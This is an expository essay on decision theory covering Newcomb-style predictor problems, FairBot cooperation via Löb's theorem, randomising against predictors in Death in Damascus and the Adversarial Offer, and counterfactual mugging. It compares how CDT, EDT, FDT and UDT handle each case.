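A one-boxing program too slow to run the predictor could have won the million. By computing the forecast, the agent in effect makes the opaque box transparent, and it then does as badly as CDT and EDT agents do with transparent boxes. UDT tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, which seems to favour taking one box. But the agent learned the forecast by calculation, not observation, and it also needs calculation to find the best policy. UDT as usually stated doesn't specify which calculations the agent should disregard.

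An agent with the predictor's code could also run it and do the opposite of what it predicts, like the contrarian. Any forecast the predictor gives will then be wrong. If the predictor tries to run the agent, the agent runs the predictor, which runs the agent again, and neither ever finishes.

The same regress can arise when two programs in a prisoner's dilemma can read each other's code. Each might be designed to cooperate if the other will, but if each runs the other to find out, neither reaches a decision. MIRI researchers avoided this by having programs search for proofs about each other. transhumanist_atom_understander's *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* describes FairBot as the simplest such program. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against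 DefectBot, which always defects.

When one FairBot meets another, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. They escape by way of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and write Prov(C) for "C has a proof" in some standard system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. If C has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. This follows from their code, so the system can prove

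Prov(C) → C

Löb's theorem shows that whenever a system proves Prov(C) → C, it also proves C. A consistent system therefore can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, though one might expect it to.

1. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then C". Gödel's method of building sentences that refer to themselves allows this.
2. If L has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Putting the two together gives a proof of C. The system therefore proves Prov(L) → Prov(C).
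3. Since it also proves Prov(C) → C, it proves Prov(L) → C.
4. But that is what L states, so the system has proved L. It can then prove Prov(L), and from step 3 it gets C.

So C has a proof. Both FairBots find it and cooperate, and neither has to run the other. Their mutual forecast is self-fulfilling, but the choice of cooperation over defection isn't arbitrary. If two programs simply aimed to match each other, mutual defection would be as consistent as mutual cooperation. FairBots cooperate because each does so exactly when it can prove that the other does. Two programs that follow this rule will cooperate even if they are written differently. At least for these programs, this clearly answers how alike two players must be, a question FDT leaves open.

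FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot would cooperate anyway and FairBot would score higher by defecting. It also has to establish that no proof of cooperation exists before it can defect, so a program that really searches for proofs must stop at some maximum length and then defect by default. In November 2026 transhumanist_atom_understander tried to remove this default with a program that searched for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acted on whichever it found first. The attempt failed because the program's condition for defecting could never be met unless arithmetic was inconsistent. The program cooperated with CooperateBot and with its own copy, but ran forever against DefectBot.

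A better version followed in December. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, uses these two conditions:

- "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates.
- "I should defect" means that a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of one's own in the search order.

This program does defect against DefectBot, and it cooperates with its copy by an argument that again uses Löb's theorem. Unlike MIRI's programs, it wouldn't automatically cooperate if arithmetic were inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the opponent cooperates, so the new program's choice would depend on which proof it reached first. Its author found the two conditions by brute force, using software that decides statements in a logic about the order of proofs. The software timed out on the match between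 two copies, and Anthropic's model Claude supplied the missing lemma. The author gives no rationale for the conditions except that they work, and the program still cooperates with CooperateBot, though defecting would score higher.

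## Tossing a coin to escape the predictor

An agent with far more computing power than the predictor gained nothing by working out the forecast, but an agent can also try to become harder to predict. If it tosses a coin and acts on the result, a predictor who can't foresee the toss can know only the odds. In Newcomb's problem, coins are mostly a nuisance that authors rule out. In some other games where a predictor forecasts the agent's choice, a coin is worth a great deal, yet CDT recommends against paying even a penny for it.

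### Coins in the two-box game

Nozick addressed coin tossing in the first endnote of his 1969 paper. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise deliberately, for example by tossing a coin or by deciding to take one box if the next object they see is blue.

Without a rule of this kind, an agent could profit by tossing a coin. Suppose the predictor knows how each agent's coin is weighted but can't foresee the toss, so it predicts whichever act is more likely. An agent whose coin gives one-boxing a 51% chance will always find the million, and 49% of the time it will also take the extra $1,000. It will average $1,000,490, which is more than a reliable one-boxer can get, whereas under Nozick's rule it would average $490.

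Neal thinks the rule is arbitrary, since randomising is an ordinary strategy in many games. He compares it to a predictor that withholds the million from anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. He also mentions a gentler rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the predictor foresees that the agent will take one box with probability q, it fills the opaque box with probability q. Then for EDT

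V(q) = q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

which is highest at q = 1. For CDT the probability p of a full box doesn't depend on what the agent now does, so

U(q) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

which is highest at q = 0. The two theories disagree just as they did before, and neither recommends a coin. The drawback, as Neal notes, is that the predictor's accuracy can fall as low as one half. With a fair coin, the forecast matches the choice only half the time.

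In Neal's example, players decide by tossing a biased coin. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee any individual toss, so it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. It is right 80% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. To an outside observer, this is an ordinary Newcomb game with R = 0.8.

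A player who has settled on the 0.8 coin can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing for her, so her opaque box is full however the coin lands. Once she knows this, the act that the coin selects gives her no further evidence about the box. If the coin selects one-boxing, EDT and CDT both recommend ignoring it and taking the $1,000 as well, as they would if the box were transparent. Her coin therefore works only if she is disposed to follow it, because a predictor who foresaw that she would ignore it would have forecast two-boxing.

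This breaks Neal's condition that nothing the agent knows about itself should change R. For games with coins, he suggests a weaker condition, that the overall chance of a correct forecast, given everything the player knows, must still be R. Here that chance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Some coins are random only from the agent's point of view. Neal imagines a player who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know whether the total is even until she adds the digits, but a predictor that simulated her thoughts would know. Much of the argument about coins depends on this difference between what the agent can foresee and what the predictor can.

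### Death in Damascus

Randomising becomes attractive when the agent wants the forecast to be wrong. Khan's traveller Tereza was in this position, in a variant of a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory. Solomon (2025) retells the original in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*. In that version, fleeing to Aleppo carries no penalty. Weeks ago, Death wrote down in his appointment book the city where he will meet you tomorrow, and the book is never wrong. You will survive only if you are in the other city.

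Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let a be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. For CDT,

U(stay in Damascus) = 10 × a

U(flee to Aleppo) = 10 × (1 − a)

As with Tereza, leaning towards either city is evidence that the other is the better choice. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where someone who decides to take both boxes, and concludes from this that the opaque one is empty, still prefers to take both.

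EDT is stable here but not very helpful. You will almost certainly die in whichever city you choose, so EDT values each at about 0 and is indifferent between them.

### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, d, he will toss a fair coin that sends you to one city or the other. Death can foresee whether you will accept the offer, and he can foresee where you will go if you refuse it, but he can't foresee how the coin will land. Averaging over the two results of the toss, the payoffs are:

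| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 5 − d | 5 − d |

If Death's forecasts are right with probability R, EDT values either city at 10 × (1 − R) and the coin at 5 − d. It therefore recommends buying the coin if

d < 10 × R − 5

If you follow EDT and the forecaster is nearly perfect, you would pay almost 5, which is half the value of your life. At R = 0.6, you would still pay up to 1.

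A traveller who follows CDT never buys the coin. The values of the two cities, 10 × a and 10 × (1 − a), always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, while the coin is worth only 5 − d. Even an undecided traveller, who values each city at exactly 5, won't pay the fee, however small it is. Lu (2018) defends CDT in *On Dicing with Death* but agrees with Ahmed about this calculation.

In the *Cheating Death in Damascus* version, your life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. CDT values the better city at $500 or more and the coin at $499, so it rejects the coin. Every traveller who saves the dollar dies if Death is a perfect predictor, and about half of those who spend it live. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would refuse the coin in real life.

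### The Adversarial Offer

Readers may distrust intuitions about an infallible Death. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death with a seller who predicts correctly only three times in four but still makes a profit.

The seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy:

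| Seller's forecast | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| He buys the first | Empty | $3 |
| He buys the second | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Both of them believe that her forecast is right with probability 0.75, and for now he has no coin.

To see why CDT buys, let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that she forecast the first box, the second box and neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, because the three probabilities sum to 1. So at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing money, and CDT values buying it at

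½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. Declining is worth nothing, so he buys.

But whichever box he buys, the seller probably foresaw it. The box contains money only if she was wrong, so his average return is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT, each box is worth $0.75, so the theory recommends keeping the dollar. The CDT buyer reaches the same value only after paying, when he takes his own choice into account.

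The seller could still profit if her predictions were much less accurate. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2 / (1 − 2ε) in the box she expects the buyer to leave. At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, CDT still assigns one of the boxes an expected gain of at least five cents, but the buyer loses about five and a half cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that most people are at least this predictable, and cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

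Suppose the buyer can choose a box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. If the seller has filled just one box, the buyer finds the money half the time, so he gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, at the seller's expense. If she has filled both, he gains $2. An EDT buyer would toss the coin for this reason, but CDT never strictly prefers to. CDT recommends whichever box looks better, and if they look equally good, the coin looks just as good as either box. A buyer who breaks such ties alphabetically will then take the first box every time, so he can follow CDT perfectly and still be predictable.

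Some CDT buyers might toss the coin whenever they are indifferent, and the seller needs another trick for them. She could adopt Nozick's rule and leave both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss. This may not work, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will keep his dollar. She would do better to watch him and remove the money if he takes out a coin. Tossing would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends against it. The buyer goes back to choosing a box deliberately and loses 25 cents on average.

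Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing only on average. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays to cancel, though he could have lost nothing by refusing both this offer and the boxes.

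CDT also changes its advice about binding oneself in Newcomb's problem, but there the predictor makes the forecast between the two pieces of advice. Here the buyer learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, and he can't influence the boxes on either day. The advice changes only because CDT treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict on Monday and as a free choice on Tuesday.

One could amend CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have chosen on Monday. He would then refuse to pay for the cancellation, since planning to buy nothing is certainly better. But he would still plan to buy a box, and lose $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain.

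### Deliberating to equilibrium

Joyce and Arntzenius, whose accounts build on Skyrms's model of deliberation, would say that these calculations stop too soon and that the agent should keep recalculating until its leanings settle, as Tereza's do on Joyce's account. In Levinstein and Soares's version of her problem, where fleeing costs $1 and your life is worth $1,000, your leanings settle when you are 50.05% sure of staying, because the two cities then look equally good.

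A merchant's offer of a coin doesn't change where deliberation ends. Lu shows that the only equilibrium in Ahmed's case gives each city a probability of one half and the coin a probability of zero. Options with nonzero probability at equilibrium must look equally good, and the coin can never look as good as both cities. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer evenly divided between the boxes thinks that each is worth at least $0.50 more than keeping his dollar, so reaching equilibrium doesn't stop him from buying one.

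William Harper thought that once the agent has reached this point, it must act as a chance device and choose each city with probability one half. Joyce allows it to pick either city for no further reason. Arntzenius thinks that CDT by then tells the agent only what to believe, not what to do. On any of these views something has to break the tie, and the agent's survival depends on whether Death can foresee how that happens.

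Schwarz separates the possibilities in a reply to Ahmed that is also called *Dicing with death*. He gives the average payoff for followers of each theory:

| Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz counts the first two rows against EDT, because the CDT traveller gets the benefit of a coin without paying for one. This seems too generous to CDT. An EDT traveller who could hand the decision to the same free and unpredictable process would value that at 5 and do it. She loses in these rows only because her options don't include it.

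The third row is Ahmed's case, and Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. No option in this case is stable on reflection. If you know that Death can foresee how your indecision will end, being undecided is worth 0 and going straight to either city looks better, so you can't settle on indecision. You can't settle on buying the coin either, because if you were sure of buying it, you would think each city gave you the same even chance for free.

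Schwarz admits that this is a little awkward but finds it intuitive. If the merchant's fee were both the traveller's arms, EDT might still recommend paying it. A traveller who is sure that he will pay may reasonably notice that Death's location no longer has anything to do with where he would otherwise have gone, and that walking to Aleppo offers the same odds and lets him keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they see that both cities are bad choices and assume that some option must be rational.

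His final suggestion concedes much of what Ahmed wanted. When the agent would abandon any decision on reflection, CDT could either make no recommendation or use a further rule to rank the states of mind the agent might end up in. If the rule ranks these states by how well the agent should expect to do while in each one, deciding to buy the coin comes first.

This further rule looks much like EDT, because it judges a decision by how things will probably go for someone who has made it. But a causal theorist can adopt it and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both survives reflection there and so the rule doesn't apply. The rule would also give the right answer in the Adversarial Offer. None of the buyer's three options survives reflection, since even a buyer who is sure he will decline should think that both boxes probably contain $3. Under the rule he should decline,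 because someone who has decided to buy a box should expect to lose $0.25, while someone who has decided to decline loses nothing.

### Lu's doubts about Death

Lu begins the defence of CDT by asking why you would pay the merchant when you could toss your own penny or let your indecision choose. If Death can't foresee the outcome of either, CDT is right to refuse the merchant's offer. Ahmed therefore has to assume that Death can foresee everything except the merchant's coin.

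Lu thinks this assumption is hard to justify. At the end of deliberation, a CDT traveller doesn't know where he will go, and it is puzzling how Death could know. Death might fit statistical models to the traveller's past, but he has never met Death before, so his past contains nothing similar. Death might instead simulate the traveller's reasoning, but Lu thinks the simulation would reach the same even balance between the cities and get no further.

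The second argument seems mistaken. A simulation that stops when the traveller finds the two cities equally good has left out whatever makes the real traveller choose one of them. If he always settles ties alphabetically, or by adding up the digits of his phone number, a complete simulation will reveal the city even though he can't name it yet. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude that such a program can't follow CDT. The seller in their example also needs far less accuracy than Death, so doubts about near-perfect prediction don't help her customers much.

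Lu then tries to explain away the intuition in favour of the coin, using two penalty-kick cases. A goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced. You have a gadget that sends your shot left or right at random without weakening it, but leaves a small scar on your hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads your face and muscles as you run up, and you should obviously use the gadget. In the second, he decides which way to dive the moment you step onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget in this case would only give you a scar, and that Ahmed's readers are confusing the second case with the first.

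The two cases differ in what the gadget can cause. But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, players without the gadget score once in a hundred attempts, and players with it score about half the time. Someone who would still play without the gadget probably doesn't believe the 99%. Lu expects the objection that no goalkeeper could do this, and answers that Death is no more believable. This implausibility is a reason to doubt the story, but it doesn't justify refusing the coin if the story is true.

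Lu accepts that CDT agents do badly against Death if they have no other way to randomise, but he blames the situation, not the theory. One could equally imagine a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal theorists do, and this would not prove the theory wrong. Causal theorists give the same reply when one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich.

The two-boxer's defence is much weaker here. He can say that the predictor chose to reward other people, and that he took all the money available to him. Death doesn't reward anyone for being irrational. He goes where he expects the traveller to be, so every traveller, whatever theory he follows, faces one safe city and one fatal one. The CDT traveller reliably picks the fatal one. Similarly, the CDT buyer usually pays for an empty box when he could have bought a full one or kept his dollar. He can't say that he did the best he could, since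 either alternative would usually have left him better off.

The seller doesn't favour people who reject CDT either. A buyer who declines gets nothing, though both boxes probably contain $3. He does better than the CDT buyer only because he doesn't hand over a dollar. The causal theorist can still defend each purchase as the best choice given what the buyer believed at the time, but the buyer could foresee that his belief about the box would change as soon as he acted on it.

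Running Newcomb's problem costs the predictor a million dollars whenever someone takes only one box, so few people will ever be asked to play. In the Adversarial Offer, the predictor makes money from CDT agents, so it has a reason to look for them.

### Safe options and cautious agents

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised a similar case, the Frustrater, with a safe option in place of the coin. You may take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that you would take one box, the other contains $100. If he predicted that you would take the envelope, each box contains $50.

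CDT's values for the two boxes add up to $100 however you divide your probabilities, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and beats the envelope. But if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his mistakes fall equally on the other two options, people who take a box average 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50.

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer seeks firmer grounds for rejecting CDT than the intuition that one should take the envelope. He adds an earlier choice between two rooms. The first contains $35, and the second contains the Frustrater's game. A CDT agent knows that she would take a box in the second room and probably find it empty, so she takes the $35. Spencer's "Guaranteed Principle" forbids this. It holds that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which some option is sure to bring her $40 to one in which every option brings her $35. Spencer thinks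 her mistake is being disposed to take a box, and that choosing the first room is sensible for someone who knows she would do that in the second.

Spencer doesn't think CDT is refuted just because it can lead an agent to a sure loss. In a variant of Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, he accepts that a CDT agent may rationally make two choices that together are sure to lose $15, because her earlier and later selves are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz defended CDT in a similar way. But this defence doesn't apply to the two rooms. If boxes A and B look equally likely to contain the $100, her earlier and later selves both value every plan that goes through the second room at $40 or more, so a conflict between them can't explain why she settles for $35.

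Solomon replies that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. He combines CDT with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring the probability makes the agent averse to risk. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that the Frustrater predicted A, 25% that he predicted B and 50% that he predicted the envelope. Box A then contains at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so it is worth

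0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

which is less than the envelope. If the agent also deliberates to equilibrium against a 90% accurate Frustrater, she ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope. She can then enter the second room without expecting to regret it. Solomon doesn't say whether risk aversion of this kind is rational. If it isn't, he thinks that causal theorists can dismiss the intuition about the envelope as one more example of it.

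He concedes that this does not help Ahmed's traveller. For someone undecided between the cities, all three options carry a 50% chance of death, so risk aversion gives no reason to prefer the coin. Solomon suggests that being indifferent to a free coin is quite sensible. If Death is waiting where you would otherwise have gone, the coin halves your risk. If he isn't, it raises your risk from zero to a half, and the two possibilities are equally likely. But that is true only while you remain undecided. Once you have chosen Aleppo, you should be almost certain that Death is there, so tossing the coin is far better than going there.

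Risk aversion helps the buyer only a little in the Adversarial Offer. With Solomon's squared probabilities, a buyer who gives each box an even chance of containing the prize values buying one at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he declines. The seller can respond by raising the prize to $5, which makes buying a box look worth $0.25 to him. If she predicts correctly 90% of the time, she pays out an average of only $0.50 per $1 box.

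Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more promising kind of caution. The buyer might entertain several sets of probabilities for the forecasts rather than just one, including a set on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. He then judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Buying either box looks bad, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every set.

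The same rule seems to work in the other cases. It favours Ahmed's coin, which is worth 5 − d wherever Death is, while each city is worth almost nothing under the least favourable probabilities. It also favours the $40 envelope. Its drawback is that the agent must give up precise probabilities and must sometimes refuse two bets even though one of them is bound to pay. Many theorists think a rational agent should always accept at least one of such a pair. Still, if this version of CDT is acceptable, the coin cases refute only the orthodox theory, which uses precise probabilities, and do not weaken the case for two-boxing.

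### Why the coin works, according to FDT

Levinstein and Soares think CDT has a deeper problem, which is that it treats Death's location as independent of the traveller's choice. An FDT agent reasons that if its output were "Aleppo", Death would have foreseen it and gone there, and the same goes for Damascus. If the output were "buy the coin", Death would have foreseen the purchase but not where the traveller would end up. FDT therefore values each city at $0 and the coin at $499. If no coin is available, it recommends staying in Damascus to save the $1 fare.

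This explains how a coin can help after Death has chosen his location. The toss breaks the connection between that location and the traveller's destination. EDT also recommends the coin, so these cases give no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Levinstein and Soares base that preference on other cases, such as the letter about termites.

Their account of the connection has a gap, though. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says of Death's appointment book that if Death is reliable, his location depends on the output of the traveller's procedure, however he makes his predictions. But the same paper describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent sees no dependence there and takes both boxes. If reliability isn't enough to establish dependence in that case, it isn't enough in Death's case either. If Death based his predictions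 on some trait like eye colour, an FDT traveller should presumably treat his location as fixed and refuse to pay for the coin, as CDT does. The Adversarial Offer raises the same difficulty. A buyer who knew that the seller relied on some bodily trait, but not which one, might also lose money by following FDT.

Levinstein and Soares also wanted a case that no standard version of CDT could escape. In Death on Olympus, the traveller can go to Aleppo or Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Dying on Olympus includes a conversation with the gods that is worth $1,501. The payoffs are:

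| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

With a perfect predictor, a traveller who climbs gets $500 and one who doesn't gets nothing. EDT and FDT recommend climbing. CDT can't recommend it, because both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is. Even the cautious version of CDT, which recommends buying Ahmed's coin and declining the seller's boxes, would recommend against climbing.

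But this more general argument is easier for a causal theorist to answer. Going to Olympus is a dominated option, as one-boxing is, so the theorist can give the same reply as in Newcomb's problem: Death is already on his way up the mountain, and anyone who meets him there would have lived forever by going anywhere else. Ahmed's coin and the seller's boxes are harder to answer, because the option that CDT rejects in those cases isn't dominated.

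## Coin flips that fix the agent's choice or the stakes

Ahmed's traveller pays for a coin toss because Death can't foresee how it will land. In two thought experiments from LessWrong, Omega tosses the coin instead, before the agent has heard of the game. The toss fixes the agent's choice in one experiment and the stakes in the other.

### An agent created by a coin toss

In *Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein, 2017), Omega offers you the usual two boxes and tells you that it created you. When it did, it tossed a fair coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega built you to take one box in this situation and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega built you to take both and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega fixed your choice. It may have given you EDT or CDT, or added one fixed rule to an ordinary messy brain.

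The coin is therefore a common cause of your choice and of what is in the box, and Omega never examines how you reason. EDT recommends one box, since everyone who takes one finds the million and everyone who takes both gets $1,000. CDT recommends both boxes, because the coin landed long ago. Treutlein thinks timeless decision theory also recommends both. The coin does not copy or model the agent's decision procedure, so the agent's output cannot affect what is in the box. A commenter who has studied FDT agrees that FDT takes both boxes and thinks this is the right choice.

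UDT's recommendation is less clear. Treutlein quotes another LessWrong writer, AlephNeil, who held that a UDT agent facing the smoking lesion would "wipe the slate clean", deleting whatever the lesion had written into its code before deciding what code to run, and so would ignore the correlation. By the same reasoning, it would take both boxes here. Treutlein objects that Omega's coin also determined how the agent would rewrite itself, so an agent that turns itself into a two-boxer has only shown that the coin came up tails. A commenter who has worked on UDT for years thinks that it does recommend one box, at least for a selfish agent. The rules of the game allow a proof that taking one box means finding the million, and according to the commenter, UDT needs only that proof.

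Treutlein was improving on an earlier puzzle by Caspar Oesterheld, in which Omega looks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. Wei Dai had replied that UDT agents could all commit to taking one box, so that whatever genes they carried would correlate with one-boxing. By studying genes, Omega would indirectly be studying their reasoning. A coin tossed before the agent exists is meant to rule this out.

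### Whether there is anything to decide

One commenter imagines three teachers of orphans, one teaching CDT, one EDT and one the rationalists' theories. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each teacher one child from each group. One pupil of each teacher takes one box and gets $1 million, and the other takes both and gets $1,000, so every teacher's pupils average $500,500. The EDT teacher's second pupil meant to take one box but, for no explained reason, took both. The coin therefore made some children rich, and EDT deserves no credit for it.

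Treutlein answers that if the teachers changed how the children decide, the correlation would disappear. If they didn't, Omega could have built the tails children so that they never found EDT convincing. He suggests, half seriously, that a reader who remains unconvinced may be in the tails world.

This answer preserves the correlation, but it also means that no argument could have led a tails child to the million. *No EDT did not get it right all along* (2022) concludes that coin-flip creation is "not a proper decision theoretic problem". In Newcomb's problem, one would want to be running a decision procedure that takes a single box, because Omega fills the box according to the procedure. In coin-flip creation, the question of which procedure one would want to be running has no answer, because the coin determines both the procedure and the contents of the box.

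Treutlein had anticipated the complaint that such an agent has no choice. He gave the compatibilist answer that physics determines everybody's choices and we still make them. But a commenter on the 2022 reply points out that Omega's agents are much more constrained than ordinary deterministic agents, which can act differently after hearing why one option is better. Omega built its agents to ignore any such advice about the boxes.

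If Omega's design works only nine times in ten, the constraint is looser and the agents have something to decide. Treutlein notes that EDT still recommends one box if the correlation is imperfect but high. However, the problem is now the smoking lesion with different prizes, because a condition fixed in advance influences both the choice and the payoff. Someone who would smoke in the smoking lesion has no new reason to leave the $1,000 behind here.

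### Being modelled, or only correlated

In Treutlein's second version, Omega still tosses the coin and creates the agent, but then simulates the agent's choice and fills the box according to the result. As before, heads agents find the million and tails agents don't. EDT's advice is unchanged, but UDT would now probably recommend one box, and FDT presumably would too, because the simulation runs the agent's own procedure. Treutlein finds it odd that the best choice should change when each choice leads to the same amount of money as before.

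Yudkowsky and Soares can explain the change, because they think that EDT respects too many correlations and CDT too few. They consider the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case "merely statistical". The coin's link to the choice is also merely statistical, but a simulation's result varies with the agent's procedure. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes on the basis of correlation alone, while an FDT agent's one-boxing depends on something that tracks its reasoning.

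Another commenter accused Treutlein of telling patients to choose treatments by confounded correlations instead of by what the treatments do. Sjölander, a statistician who also treats the lesion as a case of confounding, proposes judging a decision theory by how well a population would do if an intervention, such as education, made everyone follow it. Suppose lessons could override Omega's design. The coin would still fill half the boxes, so people would average $500,000 if everyone learned to take one box and $501,000 if everyone learned to take both.

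In Newcomb's problem, such lessons work like precommitment. Learning to take one box earns the agent more if it happens before the forecast, but not if it happens afterwards and the predictor didn't foresee the lessons. So on this measure, one-boxing earns more only if the predictor responds to whatever the lessons change, which a correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Causal theorists can accept this result.

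What the predictor modelled also matters. One commenter on Treutlein's post supposes that Omega examined you ten years ago. The commenter recommends taking both boxes if Omega worked out what you would have done *then* in the ordinary problem, because the model includes nothing you have thought since. If Omega instead worked out what you would do in the present situation, including the ten-year delay, the commenter recommends taking only one.

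Ahmed has a better case for acting on correlation alone, because nobody has tampered with the agent. A reader quotes it in the discussion of *ECL potential objections and FAQ* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this case, you must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such that it would cause you to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
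| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, and you can't affect the past, so CDT recommends it. But if the world is deterministic, everyone who takes Bet 1 finds that P is false and loses a dollar, while everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one, so EDT recommends Bet 2. A causal theorist who accepts determinism therefore has to recommend a bet that is certain to lose. The reader who quotes the case suspects a verbal trick, but the payoffs are simple, and learning from the case or changing your mind couldn't break the link between your choice and P. FDT's recommendation is less clear, because the distant past doesn't model anybody's reasoning, yet P is true exactly when the agent's procedure selects Bet 2.

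### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the other thought experiment, in which the coin sets the stakes and the agent still makes the choice. Omega, which is known to be honest, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, so it is asking you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Nothing else depends on your answer.

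| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Would refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The average for an agent who would pay is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Once the coin has landed tails, only the middle column matters to an agent who cares about what can still happen, and paying just loses $100.

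Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If its prediction is right with probability R, an agent who would pay expects 0.5 × R × $10,000 − $50, and one who would refuse expects 0.5 × (1 − R) × $10,000. Being disposed to pay is better when R is above 0.505. The formula for the two-box game, ½ + K / (2M), gives the same threshold when M is $10,000 and K is $100.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You couldn't have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused, because you didn't hear of the game until after the toss. Omega will never return, so paying can't earn you a reputation. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random coin would land heads in some branches, and you might pay for the sake of your copies there.

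CDT recommends refusing because paying the $100 gets you nothing. EDT also recommends refusing because you already know that the coin landed tails, even though paying may be excellent evidence that Omega would have rewarded you after heads. UDT recommends paying because it evaluates policies using the beliefs you had before you learned the result.

FDT in its usual form also recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula uses the observation as an input to the decision procedure but doesn't use it to revise the probabilities, so heads keeps its probability of one half. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) accordingly describes the original FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. It also shows that to act as it would have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on what it has observed.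 An agent that compares whole policies but treats tails as certain will still calculate that "pay after tails" costs $100.

### Why pay?

A commenter on Nesov's post defends UDT's answer by asking readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega had come to apologise, explaining that they would have received $10,000 if they had been someone who pays. They would then wish they were that sort of person. Before the toss, this meeting is as likely as the one in which Omega asks for money, so the commenter concludes that they should want to be someone who pays, and should therefore pay when Omega asks.

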